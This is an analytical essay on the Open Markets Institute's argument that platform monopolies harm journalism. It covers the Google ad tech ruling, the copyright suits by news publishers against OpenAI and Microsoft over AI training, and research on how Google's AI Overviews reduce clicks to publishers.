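# Barry Lynn and the Open Markets Institute on AI, News Publishers and the Survival of Journalism

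## Barry Lynn's argument that information monopolies endanger self-government

Barry Lynn is the founder and executive director of the Open Markets Institute (Open Markets), a Washington think tank that opposes monopoly. He argues that information monopolies endanger democratic self-government. An information monopoly, in his argument, is a corporation with enough control over search, advertising, distribution or AI answers to decide what people read and who earns money from it.

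The Open Markets Institute has housed a center on news and technology since 2019. In 2026 it changed the center's name from the Center for Journalism and Liberty to the Center for Media and Digital Governance. Lynn explained the change in the institute's announcement, *The Center for Journalism & Liberty Is Now the "Center for Media & Digital Governance"*: "The future of journalism cannot be separated from the future of digital governance." Courtney Radsch, the center's director, added that when the center was founded, the danger came from platforms that captured journalism's revenue and audiences, and that it now also arises in cloud computing, AI development and satellite communications.

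### How online news earns money, and how AI uses it

A news site that gives its articles away depends on visits. Some readers come directly, but many follow a link from a search engine or a social network, and publishers call these visits referral traffic. The publisher sells ad space on every page a visitor opens, and some visitors later subscribe.

Advertising on the early web worked much as it had in print. DoubleClick, founded in 1995, let sites carry display ads in standard formats and let advertisers measure the results. An advertiser who wanted a magazine's readers still had to buy space in that magazine, as Longman recounts in *Democracy, Journalism, and Monopoly* (2023), the Center's report on how to pay for news. Google bought DoubleClick in 2007 for $3.1 billion. In 2016 it began to combine DoubleClick's records of the sites people visited with personal data from its own services.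 An advertiser can now reach a *New Yorker* subscriber, to take Longman's example, on a cheaper site that the subscriber also visits, and the magazine gets nothing.

Generative AI uses news at two points. The first is training, when a developer copies a very large body of text, including news articles, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts that text well. The finished model does not open the articles again when it answers. The second is live lookup. When a user asks about something recent, the system searches for current articles and gives their text to the model, which writes an answer from them, sometimes with links. Because training draws on a publisher's archive, it raises the question of permission. Lookup can replace a reader's visit to the publisher's site and the ad the reader would have seen there, so a publisher could be paid for training and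 still lose readers.

### The argument, step by step

Lynn made the argument most briefly in the same announcement, where he said that the corporations that control digital infrastructure, advertising markets, cloud computing and, increasingly, AI "exert enormous influence over the flow of information itself." The 2023 report on journalism and monopoly makes it most fully. Phillip Longman wrote most of the report and Lynn edited it. Radsch, Karina Montoya and Sandeep Vaheesan, all of Open Markets, also worked on it.

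The argument starts from the premise that people who govern themselves must be able to hear many independent sources. Longman holds that private owners can shut those sources out as effectively as a government can. In his reading, American courts until about 40 years ago took the First Amendment to support government action against private bottlenecks as well as to forbid censorship. His best legal evidence is a 1945 antitrust case against the Associated Press, in which Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Constitution protects the freedom to publish but that "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing is not" protected. Much of the argument depends on this reading of the First Amendment, because someone who thinks the amendment restrains only the state can accept all the facts about Google that follow and still reject the conclusion.

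Lynn cites examples of the principle from American history. The Post Office Act of 1792 set uniform postal rates, with low rates for printed matter, and the number of newspapers in the mail rose from 1.9 million in 1800 to 39 million in 1840. In 1848 New York required telegraph companies to carry messages in order of arrival and at one price. In 1910 Congress extended common carriage, the duty to serve all customers on the same terms, to telegraph and telephone companies across the country. In the early 1940s the Federal Communications Commission forced NBC to give up the radio network that became ABC.

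Practice did not always match the principle. Western Union had a near-total monopoly of the telegraph by 1866, eighteen years after New York's law. Under the financier Jay Gould, Western Union and the Associated Press cut off newspapers that would not sign with both. Longman also admits that the old system left press barons in place and gave minority voices too little room.

Independent sources need money. Few people will pay the full cost of reporting on a city council, so American papers sold their readers' attention to advertisers. Benjamin Franklin filled about 45 percent of the *Pennsylvania Gazette* with ads. In the nineteenth century, advertising cut the price of a typical paper from six cents to one. Longman prefers advertising to the alternatives because a paper with hundreds of small advertisers doesn't depend on any single politician, billionaire or foundation. He also thinks paywalls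 exclude too many citizens.

Then a few intermediaries took the revenue. By Longman's figures, Google's parent Alphabet collected $218 billion from advertising in 2021, Meta $115 billion and Amazon $31 billion, together 74 percent of the world's spending on digital ads. Those totals are a poor measure of how much the companies took from publishers. Meta sells space only on its own platforms, and Mulholland (2025), in *Our remedies proposal in the DOJ ad tech case*, described Google's tool for publishers as "a small part of our business." The publisher's share of each dollar that advertisers spend on its own pages is more telling. Google puts that share at 69 cents, a British study of the supply chain put it at 51, and a study by *The Guardian* suggested about 30.

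Control of distribution also brings power over what people read. In 2018, *Wired* magazine published a critical cover story about Facebook, and its traffic from Facebook then fell by 90 percent for four weeks. Longman treats this as confirmation of Facebook's domination. The timing alone cannot establish a motive, but an editor who sees such a drop may well become more careful, whatever the cause. Meta's removal of news from its platforms in Canada is a clearer case, since nobody disputes that it was a response to the country's law on payment for news.

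Lynn's final point is that policy allowed all this and can undo it. The Reagan administration relaxed merger rules in 1982 and 1984. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 removed legal barriers between lines of business. In the same year Congress passed Section 230, which freed online services from liability for what their users post, as if they were telephone companies, but still let them choose among speakers, which telephone companies could never do.

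Longman proposes reversing each of these changes. Platforms would keep their legal protection only if they served everyone on the same published terms. Owners of essential networks would have to leave related businesses such as publishing and advertising. Congress would ban ads targeted using personal data, and publishers could bargain jointly with platforms over payment.

The proposed ban on targeting could cost small publishers money. According to a January 2024 essay in the *Washington Monthly*, which makes the same case for general readers, small publications like the magazine itself "were able to rejuvenate their finances" in the 2000s through online ads, including ads aimed at individual readers and placed through an exchange that Google controlled. If targeting once helped them, the harm may lie in who owns the exchange and what it charges. Longman would answer that without personal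 data, advertisers must again choose publications based on who reads them. That is plausible for the *New Yorker* but less obviously true of a small-town daily.

### Did monopoly cause the collapse, or did the internet?

A rival explanation attributes the decline of newspapers to competition rather than monopoly. Craigslist and similar sites offered classified ads, a major source of newspaper revenue, for free or at low prices. Readers also began dividing their attention among games, video and social media, and advertisers followed them. If this explanation is right, newspapers would have shrunk under any antitrust policy.

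Longman concedes much of this. He writes that many newspapers had already lost significant classified revenue to Craigslist and other sites before online display ads gave them some relief. He also says that much of what publishers lost to Google, Facebook and Amazon is "due simply to new products and changing habits." But he replies that people never stopped reading news. North American adults spend an average of 48 minutes a day on news online, and advertisers still pay well to reach them, but the money now goes to the platforms.

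That reply shows that some diversion took place, but not how much. Time spent reading does not determine the price of an ad. The web created an enormous supply of other places to advertise, which would push prices down even if a dozen exchanges competed. Longman does not estimate how much of the loss each cause accounts for.

His figures allow a rough check. If publishers keep 51 cents of each dollar, a rise to 69 cents would increase their income from those ads by about 35 percent, and abolishing every fee would not quite double it. This calculation leaves out any effect of Google's conduct on ad prices and the business that moved to cheaper sites, both of which favor Longman. Even so, a gain of that size would matter greatly to a struggling newsroom but would not bring back classified advertising.

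The report also blames chain stores and bank mergers, which removed many of the local businesses that used to advertise in local papers. This third cause is an antitrust problem, but not one of information monopoly. Longman says his reforms will not rebuild that advertising base and that community journalism may need public or charitable money in the near term. The *Washington Monthly* essay is much bolder and calls the decline of journalism "a direct result of specific, boneheaded policy choices." The evidence supports the weaker claim that the platforms' control of advertising made a serious decline worse, but not the claim that there would have been no such decline without them.

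### The Google ad tech case

A court has now ruled on one link in the chain. The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over the software that sells ads on websites. Publishers manage their ad space with an ad server, and Google's is called DFP. The space then goes to an exchange, which Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC* describes as a marketplace that collects and ranks bids in real time. Google's exchange is called AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized both markets and had unlawfully tied the two products together, so that publishers who wanted AdX had to take DFP.

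Google had also written auction rules in its own favor. One of them, Last Look, let Google see the best competing bid before AdX made its own. Montoya (2026) writes in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business* that such policies led publishers to overpay to connect with advertisers and gave Google control over how publishers priced their ad space.

This strongly supports Longman's account of a middleman who overcharges, but gives weaker support to his account of how the middleman gained that position. The turning point in that account is Google's purchase of DoubleClick, and according to Google's summary in Mulholland's post, the court found that the company's acquisitions and its tools for advertisers did not harm competition.

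The government wanted Google to sell AdX and eventually divest DFP. In September 2026 Brinkema refused, calling divestiture "neither realistic nor needed," as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* lists the practical reasons. There was no obvious buyer, since a sale to Microsoft would prompt its own antitrust review. A sale would take three to five years in a market that changes faster than that, appeals would delay any relief, and the disruption might hurt small publishers who use DFP for free.

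Brinkema ordered Google to change its conduct instead. The Department of Justice (2026) called the result "substantial relief." Google must connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, an open-source system for real-time bidding, and AdX must send live bids to competing ad servers. A publisher can therefore leave DFP without losing the advertisers who buy through AdX. The court also ordered Google to share data and barred it from favoring itself in bidding.

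Montoya, who had earlier argued that a breakup was both feasible and necessary, calls these measures a good first step but doubts that they will end the monopoly. The order lasts six years instead of the fifteen the plaintiffs requested. The judge rejected nearly all the provisions against retaliation and exempted DV360, the tool that large advertisers use. Montoya also faults the judge for discounting evidence that Google had replaced abandoned policies with new ones that had the same effect, and that it had violated remedies in other countries. That record is relevant to whether rules of conduct can work against a company that owns every stage of the sale.

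The practical objections to a sale are also serious, and Montoya's explanation for the lack of a buyer, that interested companies could not commit before examining the business, answers only one of them. Publishers will be able to judge the result by whether their share of each dollar rises, but they will have to wait. Rijo (2026) reported in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* that the two sides were still disputing the timetable in October 2026, and that under Google's draft publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 months. The case did not seek restitution for what publishers had already lost.

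### From advertising to AI

Another reason Brinkema gave for not breaking up Google was that AI might "threaten the stability and growth" of display advertising on the open web, though she accepted that AI had advanced less in ad tech than in search. Open Markets had taken nearly the opposite view of AI three years earlier.

*AI in the Public Interest* (2023), which the Open Markets Institute wrote with the Center, argued that a handful of large technology companies were already in a position to control AI because they could exploit their existing monopolies and co-opt other companies. Its list of expected harms, as reproduced by beSpacific, includes "the decline of news and journalism" and the undermining of pay for creative work. Longman's older pattern applies with little change, since a company that owns the computing power, the data or the route to the user can set terms for everyone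 who depends on it. The institute's later brief, *AI and Market Concentration*, also applies the older remedy, proposing that cloud computing be regulated as a public utility with fair and non-discriminatory access.

The judge and the institute disagree about whether AI brings Google new rivals or new products. In the separate ruling on Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta also expected AI to provide competition, but Montoya argues that events since then have gone Google's way. The answer may matter less to news publishers than either side assumes. A reader who gets the news from OpenAI's chatbot instead of Google's results page still hasn't visited the newspaper, and several competing answer services could each use the paper's reporting and send few readers back. Competition among these services would help publishers only if publishers could withhold their work or charge for it, which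 depends on copyright and bargaining power as much as on the number of AI companies.

### Critics of the antimonopoly view

A similar doubt applies to the program as a whole. Zach Carter reviewed Lynn's book *Liberty From All Masters* for *The American Prospect*, and he and Lynn then published an exchange, *Debating Antitrust Policy and Efficient Markets*, on whether markets become efficient once monopoly is gone. News is a hard case for the view that they do. Advertisers pay to reach readers and have no particular interest in the city council. Print newspapers covered the council because they sold sports, comics and politics as one bundle and their editors chose how to spend the proceeds. Online, readers find articles individually, so even a perfectly competitive ad market could fund sports coverage but not council reporting.

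Critics on the left have described antimonopoly politics as a defense of inefficient and exploitative small businessmen, a charge that the LPE Project's *Anti-Monopolism as an Ideology of the Left* rejects. Economists have looked for broader harms from concentration. Noahpinion's *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement* lists studies that find higher markups and lower wages in concentrated markets, but marks the evidence on prices after mergers and on total output as doubtful. These findings concern the economy at large and cannot establish what happened to newspapers.

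The most prominent recent attack came in May 2026, when *The Atlantic* published "The Antitrust Theory of Everything," Jonathan Chait's 5,000-word article on Open Markets and its allies. The title suggests the complaint that the movement blames monopoly for too much. In *Our response to the article, "The Antitrust Theory of Everything"*, the Open Markets Institute welcomed the debate and said that people can see for themselves what concentrated power has done. It named medical and housing costs, social media's effect on children, farmers forced off their land, noncompete clauses, small businesses dependent on Amazon, and a free press "censored and starved for cash by tech platforms." The institute later accused Chait of misrepresenting its work and leaving out essential facts. The magazine declined to print its letter, according to the institute's *Barry Lynn Responds to The Atlantic*.

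The first reply, a list of grievances from six parts of life, is a weak answer to the charge of overreach. A critic of a "theory of everything" would expect such a list, and each item needs its own evidence that monopoly was the main cause. The findings against Google provide some of that evidence for the press. The statement's other point, that economists generally agree policy helps shape markets, is true but far weaker than the claim that policy destroyed the business of news.

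## Scraping and copyright in the case against OpenAI and Microsoft

Publishers can charge AI companies for their work only if the law lets them refuse permission. The main question in a group of lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft before a federal judge in New York is whether American law does so. Open Markets supports the publishers and argues that companies that trained on news without permission gained an unfair lead over those that obeyed the law. But the Justice Department has told the same judge that a duty to pay for training would leave AI to the richest companies.

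### What the companies copied

AI developers gather much of their training text by scraping, the copying of web pages by programs called crawlers. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) divides the process into three stages: collecting the text, training the model on it and answering users. Much of the legal dispute is about whether a court should judge these stages separately.

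*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Two of them, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, also accuse the companies of removing copyright attribution from articles, as their lawyers explain in Loevy + Loevy's *Digital Publishers The Intercept and The Center for Investigative Reporting Fight Back*. Text is harder to trace to its owner without attribution.

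News is good training data because it is edited, dated prose on almost every subject, and publishers add to it daily. A local paper may hold the only written account of a school board vote. Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026), which local publishers filed in June, credits their journalism with helping to build a company now worth nearly one trillion dollars. It is hard to say how much it helped. Removing one newspaper from the training data would probably make a model only slightly worse, while removing all of them would do a good deal more harm.

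The publishers also object to ChatGPT's browsing function, which OpenAI added in early 2023. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, ChatGPT finds pages through Microsoft's Bing and then requests the full text of those that look relevant. This copying is separate from the copying done for training, so a ruling on training would not necessarily settle whether it is lawful.

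### The cases before Judge Stein

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that a dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025. The news plaintiffs include the *New York Daily News*, the *Chicago Tribune*, the *Denver Post* and Ziff Davis, which owns more than 45 digital publications. More suits have followed. *With Lawsuits and New Laws, News Publishers Gain Leverage Against AI Developers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported one in June by publishers that together own nearly 400 newspapers.

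The court's *Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed some of Ziff Davis's claims and put on hold those about models not already in the combined litigation, including o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The first ruling on fair use may therefore concern models that OpenAI has long since replaced, though its reasoning would also apply to their successors.

Both sides asked Stein in September 2026 for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. On November 6 he accepted 56 amicus briefs, written arguments from people and groups who are not parties to the case. He had not ruled when the Authors Alliance, which supports OpenAI's side, discussed the case on November 20. Matthew Sag notes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that the decision will be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

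### Is training fair use?

Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market or value. When judges consider the purpose, they ask whether the use is "transformative," meaning that it adds something new or serves a different end instead of replacing the original.

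OpenAI and Microsoft say their models learn from articles and don't reproduce them. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that OpenAI relies on two California decisions from June 2025, both about books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge called training transformative, "spectacularly so." In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found fair use.

The Department of Justice also cites a 2015 ruling that binds Stein, in which the federal appeals court for New York let Google scan whole books for a search tool that showed users only snippets. The department argues that training cannot by itself replace a newspaper, because it reveals nothing to the public. If ChatGPT later reproduces an article, a court can judge that output separately.

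The separation is less clear in practice, because OpenAI copies articles to sell answers. The appeals court did examine Google's different uses one at a time, but it approved the snippets partly because they revealed so little of each book. The publishers say that OpenAI's answers replace their work. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that their motion quotes Microsoft's lead counsel, who said that chatbots are "actually designed to answer your question" instead of supplying a list of links. OpenAI cites studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers are not commercial substitutes for the *Times*.

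Chhabria considered a broader kind of harm, now known as market dilution. He wrote that a model might flood the market with competing books and hurt authors even if none of those books copied theirs. He thought developers would generally have to pay for training because of this harm. But he ruled for Meta because the authors in that case had barely raised the point. As Sag stresses, his remarks on dilution were therefore not needed for the decision and are not binding.

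The department rejects dilution outright. As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked, and nobody thinks she owed him money each time she published. The comparison works well against the idea that learning from a text creates a debt, but less well against Chhabria's worry about scale, because Didion could write only so many books. The Authors Alliance also answers that worry, arguing in a brief quoted in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it." A dilution rule written for chatbots could later apply to human authors who build on earlier work.

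The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports OpenAI in the New York case. In a joint brief with the Chamber of Progress in another AI lawsuit, *In re Mosaic*, it argued that copyright exists to prevent infringement, not creative competition (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026). It said judges would impede useful general-purpose tools if they let speculative competitive harms decide the outcome.

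The *Times* does not need the broadest version of dilution. It says that ChatGPT competes directly with its journalism, whereas the California authors failed to show that AI answers competed with their books. A September 2026 decision of the Third Circuit, another appeals court, gives that argument some support, though it does not bind Stein. According to The Rio Times in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the court found that ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defense for training a legal search tool on summaries from its rival Westlaw, but distinguished that tool from generative AI.

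Copyright doesn't protect facts, which is a harder problem for publishers. OpenAI has picked out some of the least creative works in the case, including sports results from July 13, 1941, and Colorado snow totals for a day in October 2023. Those are extreme examples, and a long investigative article contains far more protected writing. But the expensive part of an investigation may be finding a single fact, such as the name of an official who took a bribe, and anyone may restate that fact in new words. Even if the *Times* wins its claim over training, chatbots could still repeat what its reporters discovered.

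Sag, a law professor at Emory University who formally supports neither side, leaves the publishers more room to argue their case than the department does. He considers training highly transformative and dilution a collective harm that individual copyrights are badly suited to address. Yet Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as market harm in appropriate circumstances, and that it may matter whether a developer had lawful access to what it copied. A publisher with evidence that a company bypassed its paywall would thus have a better case than one whose articles were free.

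### Open Markets' brief and the theory of lawbreaking as competition

The Open Markets Institute argues in its amicus brief that "AI giants are breaking copyright law to undermine journalism" and to gain an unfair advantage over competing AI companies that follow the rules.

Scraping puts AI developers that pay for news at a disadvantage. If one developer buys licenses before training a model on news and another scrapes the same articles without paying, the second can spend what it saves on computing power or lower prices. The first must then start scraping too or fall behind. If this goes on long enough, the companies most willing to take the material will dominate AI, and publishers will have to deal with them. This concern connects the brief to Lynn's larger argument about monopoly and the press.

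Open Markets has held for some time that copyright does more than protect owners. Its *Open Markets Submits Public Comment on Artificial Intelligence & Copyright* (2023) called copyright "a critical part of structuring the market." On this view, decisions about fair use also set rules for how companies may compete.

Sandeep Vaheesan, the institute's legal director, set out the legal theory in a September 2026 paper. Open Markets Institute's *When Breaking the Law Becomes a Business Strategy* summarizes his argument that companies that systematically violate laws to undercut their rivals are using an unfair method of competition, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can and should act. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, names labor, consumer, copyright and environmental law. On this theory, a warehouse that underpays its staff and an AI company that infringes copyright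 would both be competing by avoiding costs that law-abiding rivals pay.

In 1914, Congress gave the FTC power over "unfair methods of competition", which covers some conduct that the other antitrust laws do not. The Supreme Court accepted a related argument in *FTC v. R.F. Keppel & Bro.* (1934), a case about candy sold to children with an element of gambling. Manufacturers who refused on principle to sell candy that way were losing business to those who did.

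An FTC case could fill two gaps that private lawsuits leave. An AI company that paid for its training data cannot sue a rival for infringing somebody else's articles, and damages may come too late or be too small to change anyone's behavior. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors over pirated books. By 2026, as it prepared to go public, the company was valued at $965 billion, according to MTSU's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, which makes the payment about 0.16 percent of its value. This comparison is crude, since the company was worth far less when it settled and most of its value has nothing to do with those books, but a company that expects such growth could reasonably treat the settlement as a cost of growing. Sag's complaint that individual rights fit collective harms poorly also supports Vaheesan's argument, because a public agency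 can act for a whole market.

But the theory has a serious gap, because it assumes that the companies broke the law, which is what Stein has to decide. If training is fair use, a developer that bought licenses paid for material it could have used for free, and its rival's advantage was lawful. Open Markets cannot prove infringement by pointing to the advantage that infringement would bring. It can try to raise competition under the fourth fair use factor, since the Supreme Court has said that judges may consider the public benefits of copying, and a more concentrated AI industry would reduce those benefits.

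The word "systematically" is also hard to apply to training on news. An employer who ignores the minimum wage knows what the law requires, but a developer who trains on news can cite two judges who accepted a similar defense. Downloading books from a pirate site fits Vaheesan's description much better, as does deliberately removing copyright notices, if the publishers can prove it.

The FTC might be able to act without a copyright violation. In an October 2023 comment, discussed in the George Mason University law review article *Generative AI*, the commission suggested that misuse of copyrighted material could be an unfair method of competition. Mark Meador of the FTC has since called for the agency to make more use of its seldom-used power to act against such methods, according to Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority*. But an FTC case against AI training looks unlikely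 while the administration is telling a federal court that training is lawful.

### The Justice Department's competition argument

The department filed its statement on September 1, 2026, in what appears to be the government's first intervention in the AI training cases. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) explains that the statement is only advisory. The department argues that if training required licenses, "only the largest technology companies might have the capital necessary to pay." It says this would give those companies an oligopoly on training, and the fees would be "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies," which have the biggest archives. It argues that training without paying for licenses would help independent writers compete and could direct readers to dissenting sources.

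This is a respectable antimonopoly argument, since a fixed cost weighs more on a small company than on Microsoft. An essay in Lawfare makes the general case that limits on copyright encourage competition, and describes fair use as perhaps the most important of them. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that has campaigned against the power of the big platforms, also filed on OpenAI's side, so people who distrust large technology companies can evidently take either side of the copyright question.

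The department doesn't estimate the fees, though, and says in a footnote that it takes no position on whether licensing would be financially or logistically feasible. Without an estimate, readers can't tell whether licenses would add much to what a developer already spends on chips and electricity. Sag says that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. If he is right, even the richest company couldn't buy all the licenses it needed, so the result would not be quite the oligopoly that the department predicts.

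Open Markets' answer to the concern about cost is collective licensing, which its Center proposed in April 2026 and which would let a developer get permission from many publishers at once. A fee tied to revenue would cost a start-up little. In its own statement, the department mentions that the president has encouraged Congress to consider collective rights systems, although without addressing when developers should need a license.

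The department has a point about who would receive the money, since payment by volume would favor the *Times* over a county weekly. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, took up the theme in *Local News Could Lose in The New York Times vs. OpenAI Case* (2026). Many local publishers disagree. Some are suing OpenAI themselves, and others joined a brief arguing that unpaid use of news threatens community journalism, described in Rebuild Local News' *Local News Publishers, Unions and Advocacy Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026). They may be wrong about how the money would be divided, but they know their own finances better than the department does.

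Both competition arguments could be right, because Open Markets compares companies that paid with companies that didn't, while the department compares a market with fees to one without them. In that case, the remedy would matter as much as the verdict. The worst outcome for competition would be if Stein required licenses only from now on, because OpenAI would keep what it had learned from free copying while each newcomer would have to pay. Requiring payment for past copying would narrow that gap, but it would also create the heavy liability that the department fears.

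### Consent and disclosure

An opt-out system lets an AI company use an article until the publisher refuses, while an opt-in system makes the company wait for the publisher's consent. OpenAI favors opt-out, and says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it pioneered ways for organizations to tell its crawlers how they may use content for search or training. The Center favors opt-in and has asked the European Commission for consent-based AI training. It also joined a coalition letter against a reported Australian plan to exempt AI companies from copyright obligations when they train their models.

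Opt-out gives publishers limited protection because blocking a crawler today does not remove their archives from a model trained last year, and the crawler may still find their articles on other sites. The Open Markets Institute complained in a newsletter that even legislatures sympathetic to creators were leaving creators to detect and challenge misuse. Opt-in is more practical for news than for old forum posts and abandoned blogs, because a developer can usually find the owner's name on a news page. This weakens the usual objection that nobody can ask permission of everyone who has ever posted on the web.

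Publishers need to know what a company has copied before they can sensibly give or refuse consent. California requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, claiming that it violates the First Amendment, and a district court declined to suspend it while the case continued. In July 2026 the Open Markets Institute (2026) joined a brief by the AI Coalition of Data Integrity asking the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to uphold that decision in *X.AI v. Bonta*. Karina Montoya of the Center said that "transparency is not censorship," and the coalition argues that governments have long been able to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

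Longman sees the First Amendment as a reason for government to act against private control of information, but in this case xAI uses it to protect itself from government. The law requires much less than the Center wants, since developers don't have to seek permission or pay. A small newspaper may not even be able to tell from a general description of a dataset whether its own articles are in it. But the description could give the paper grounds to ask, and save it the expense of suing to find out.

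## Google's AI Overviews and the traffic that publishers lose

A publisher that objects to OpenAI's use of its articles can block the company's crawler and still appear in Google's search results. For a long time, publishers could not keep their articles out of Google's AI answers without hurting their visibility in search, because Google used the pages it crawled for search to write those answers too. Google calls the answers AI Overviews and usually places them above the links. In the best experiment so far, AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40 percent on the searches where they appeared.

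### How Google produces an overview

Google shows AI Overviews on only some searches. A language model writes each overview from pages that Google has just found, and links to some of them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) likens this to retrieval-augmented generation, and regulators call this use of fetched pages "grounding." AI Mode replaces the usual results page with a conversation with Google's Gemini model. In June 2026, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reported that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than one billion.

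A publisher that blocked Google's search crawler would have kept its articles out of the overviews but also vanished from search. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* describes the narrower controls that the company offered. One, Google-Extended, let a site opt out of training Gemini models but did not keep its pages out of overviews. Other controls, which limited the preview text that Google could show, did apply to overviews, but they also removed the preview from ordinary results, where it gives readers a reason to click.

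Radsch (2026), in *UK Regulator Staunches Google's AI Content Grab*, calls this arrangement "compelled consent," a phrase she credits to the British competition authority. Newspapers agreed to let Google copy their pages to attract readers, and Google then used the copies for a product that keeps readers on Google. Newspapers could in theory leave, but few that depend on search could do so in practice, because Google handles more than 90 percent of general searches in the UK.

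### What happened when researchers removed the overviews

Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured the effect of the overviews by removing them for some users. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 US adults who used Google and Chrome on a desktop computer, and paid them to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. The extension deleted each overview for another 374 and moved the links up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. More than 95 percent of people in the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

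The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview, so the researchers could compare similar searches with and without one. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) gives the revised results, which differ slightly from those in the April draft. Overviews appeared on about 41 percent of searches. On those searches, people averaged 0.62 clicks to outside websites per search when the extension hid the overview and 0.37 when they saw it. The share of searches that ended without a click was 54 percent with the overview hidden and 73 percent with it shown. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate, as one would expect if the overviews caused the difference.

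About 410 of every 1,000 searches show an overview. Those 410 searches send websites about 152 clicks, roughly 100 fewer than the 254 or so they would send without overviews. The other 590 searches produce some 370 clicks, at the rate in the April draft. Websites therefore lose about a sixth of the clicks they would otherwise get from Google. The 40 percent in Radsch's headline applies only to searches with an overview, but the total loss will grow if Google shows overviews more often.

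Links inside the overviews make up for little of the lost traffic. Radsch says they supplied about 7 percent of outbound clicks on those searches, and Agarwal and Sen say about 8 percent, so perhaps a dozen of the 152 clicks came from these links.

In the April draft, the entire loss came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google placed more than 80 percent of them. Clicks on the first ordinary result fell from 0.23 to 0.12 per search when an overview appeared there. Overviews lower down had no measurable effect. But Google may put overviews lower on searches where people would click anyway, so moving every overview down might not bring back all the lost visits.

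People who lost their overviews rated the quality of Google's results, and the ease of finding information, about the same as people who kept them. The claim in Radsch's headline, that overviews "give users nothing," is broader than the survey supports, because someone who saved ten seconds on a question about oven temperatures might not rate Google any higher two weeks later. But Google says that its AI features make people "more satisfied with Search," and a large increase in satisfaction should have shown up in the survey answers.

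AI Mode reduced clicks further, to 0.36 per search, compared with 0.52 for ordinary Google across all searches. Its users were also less satisfied. Many left the study or installed tools to restore the old results, so the people who stayed probably liked AI Mode better than most would. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat that part of the experiment as exploratory.

The main experiment covered only desktop computers, while most searches take place on phones. Radsch expects worse losses on phones, which is plausible given the small screens but untested. The researchers counted clicks to all websites, not just news sites, and people may respond differently to an overview about a football score than to one about a corruption inquiry. The experiment also lasted only two weeks, which is too short to show whether people come to rely on overviews or whether publishers produce less once they have fewer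 readers.

### Google's defense

Google maintains that it sends websites about as many clicks as before, and that the clicks are better. Its head of Search said so in 2025 without publishing the data, according to Radsch. Agarwal and Sen found no sign that the clicks were better. People who reached a website after seeing an overview stayed about as long, and left immediately about as often, as people who had seen none.

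The claim about volume is harder to test this way, because total clicks could hold steady from year to year even though overviews reduce them, if people search more for other reasons. Google also says that its AI features lead people to search more often, and the experiment can't rule that out. Participants averaged 98 searches over the two weeks, and overviews could have changed that number by anywhere from a drop of about 12 to a gain of about 22. But any extra searching did not make up for the lost clicks. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw the overviews made about 16 clicks in two weeks, while people who didn't made about 24.

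An earlier study by the Pew Research Center tracked 68,879 searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary link on 8 percent of visits with an AI summary and 15 percent without one. Google called the method unrepresentative, according to Particle.news' *Google AI Overviews Halve Clicks as Google and Pew Disagree on Impact*. Pew's comparison does have a weakness, since Google may show summaries mainly on questions where people would click less anyway. The experiment suggests that this matters little. In the April draft, when the extension hid the overviews, searches that would have triggered one still drew 0.61 clicks, compared with 0.66 for other searches.

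Neither study measured how much traffic publishers lost from one year to the next, but Digital Content Next, a trade group for premium publishers, asked its members. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, the median publisher's traffic from Google Search was 10 percent lower than a year before, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, and twice as many publishers reported declines as gains. These publishers have an interest in showing losses, and some of the decline may come from readers moving to chatbots. Still, the size of the decline is believable, because Pew found summaries on 18 percent of searches, and a 40 percent loss of clicks on those searches would reduce total clicks by about 7 percent.

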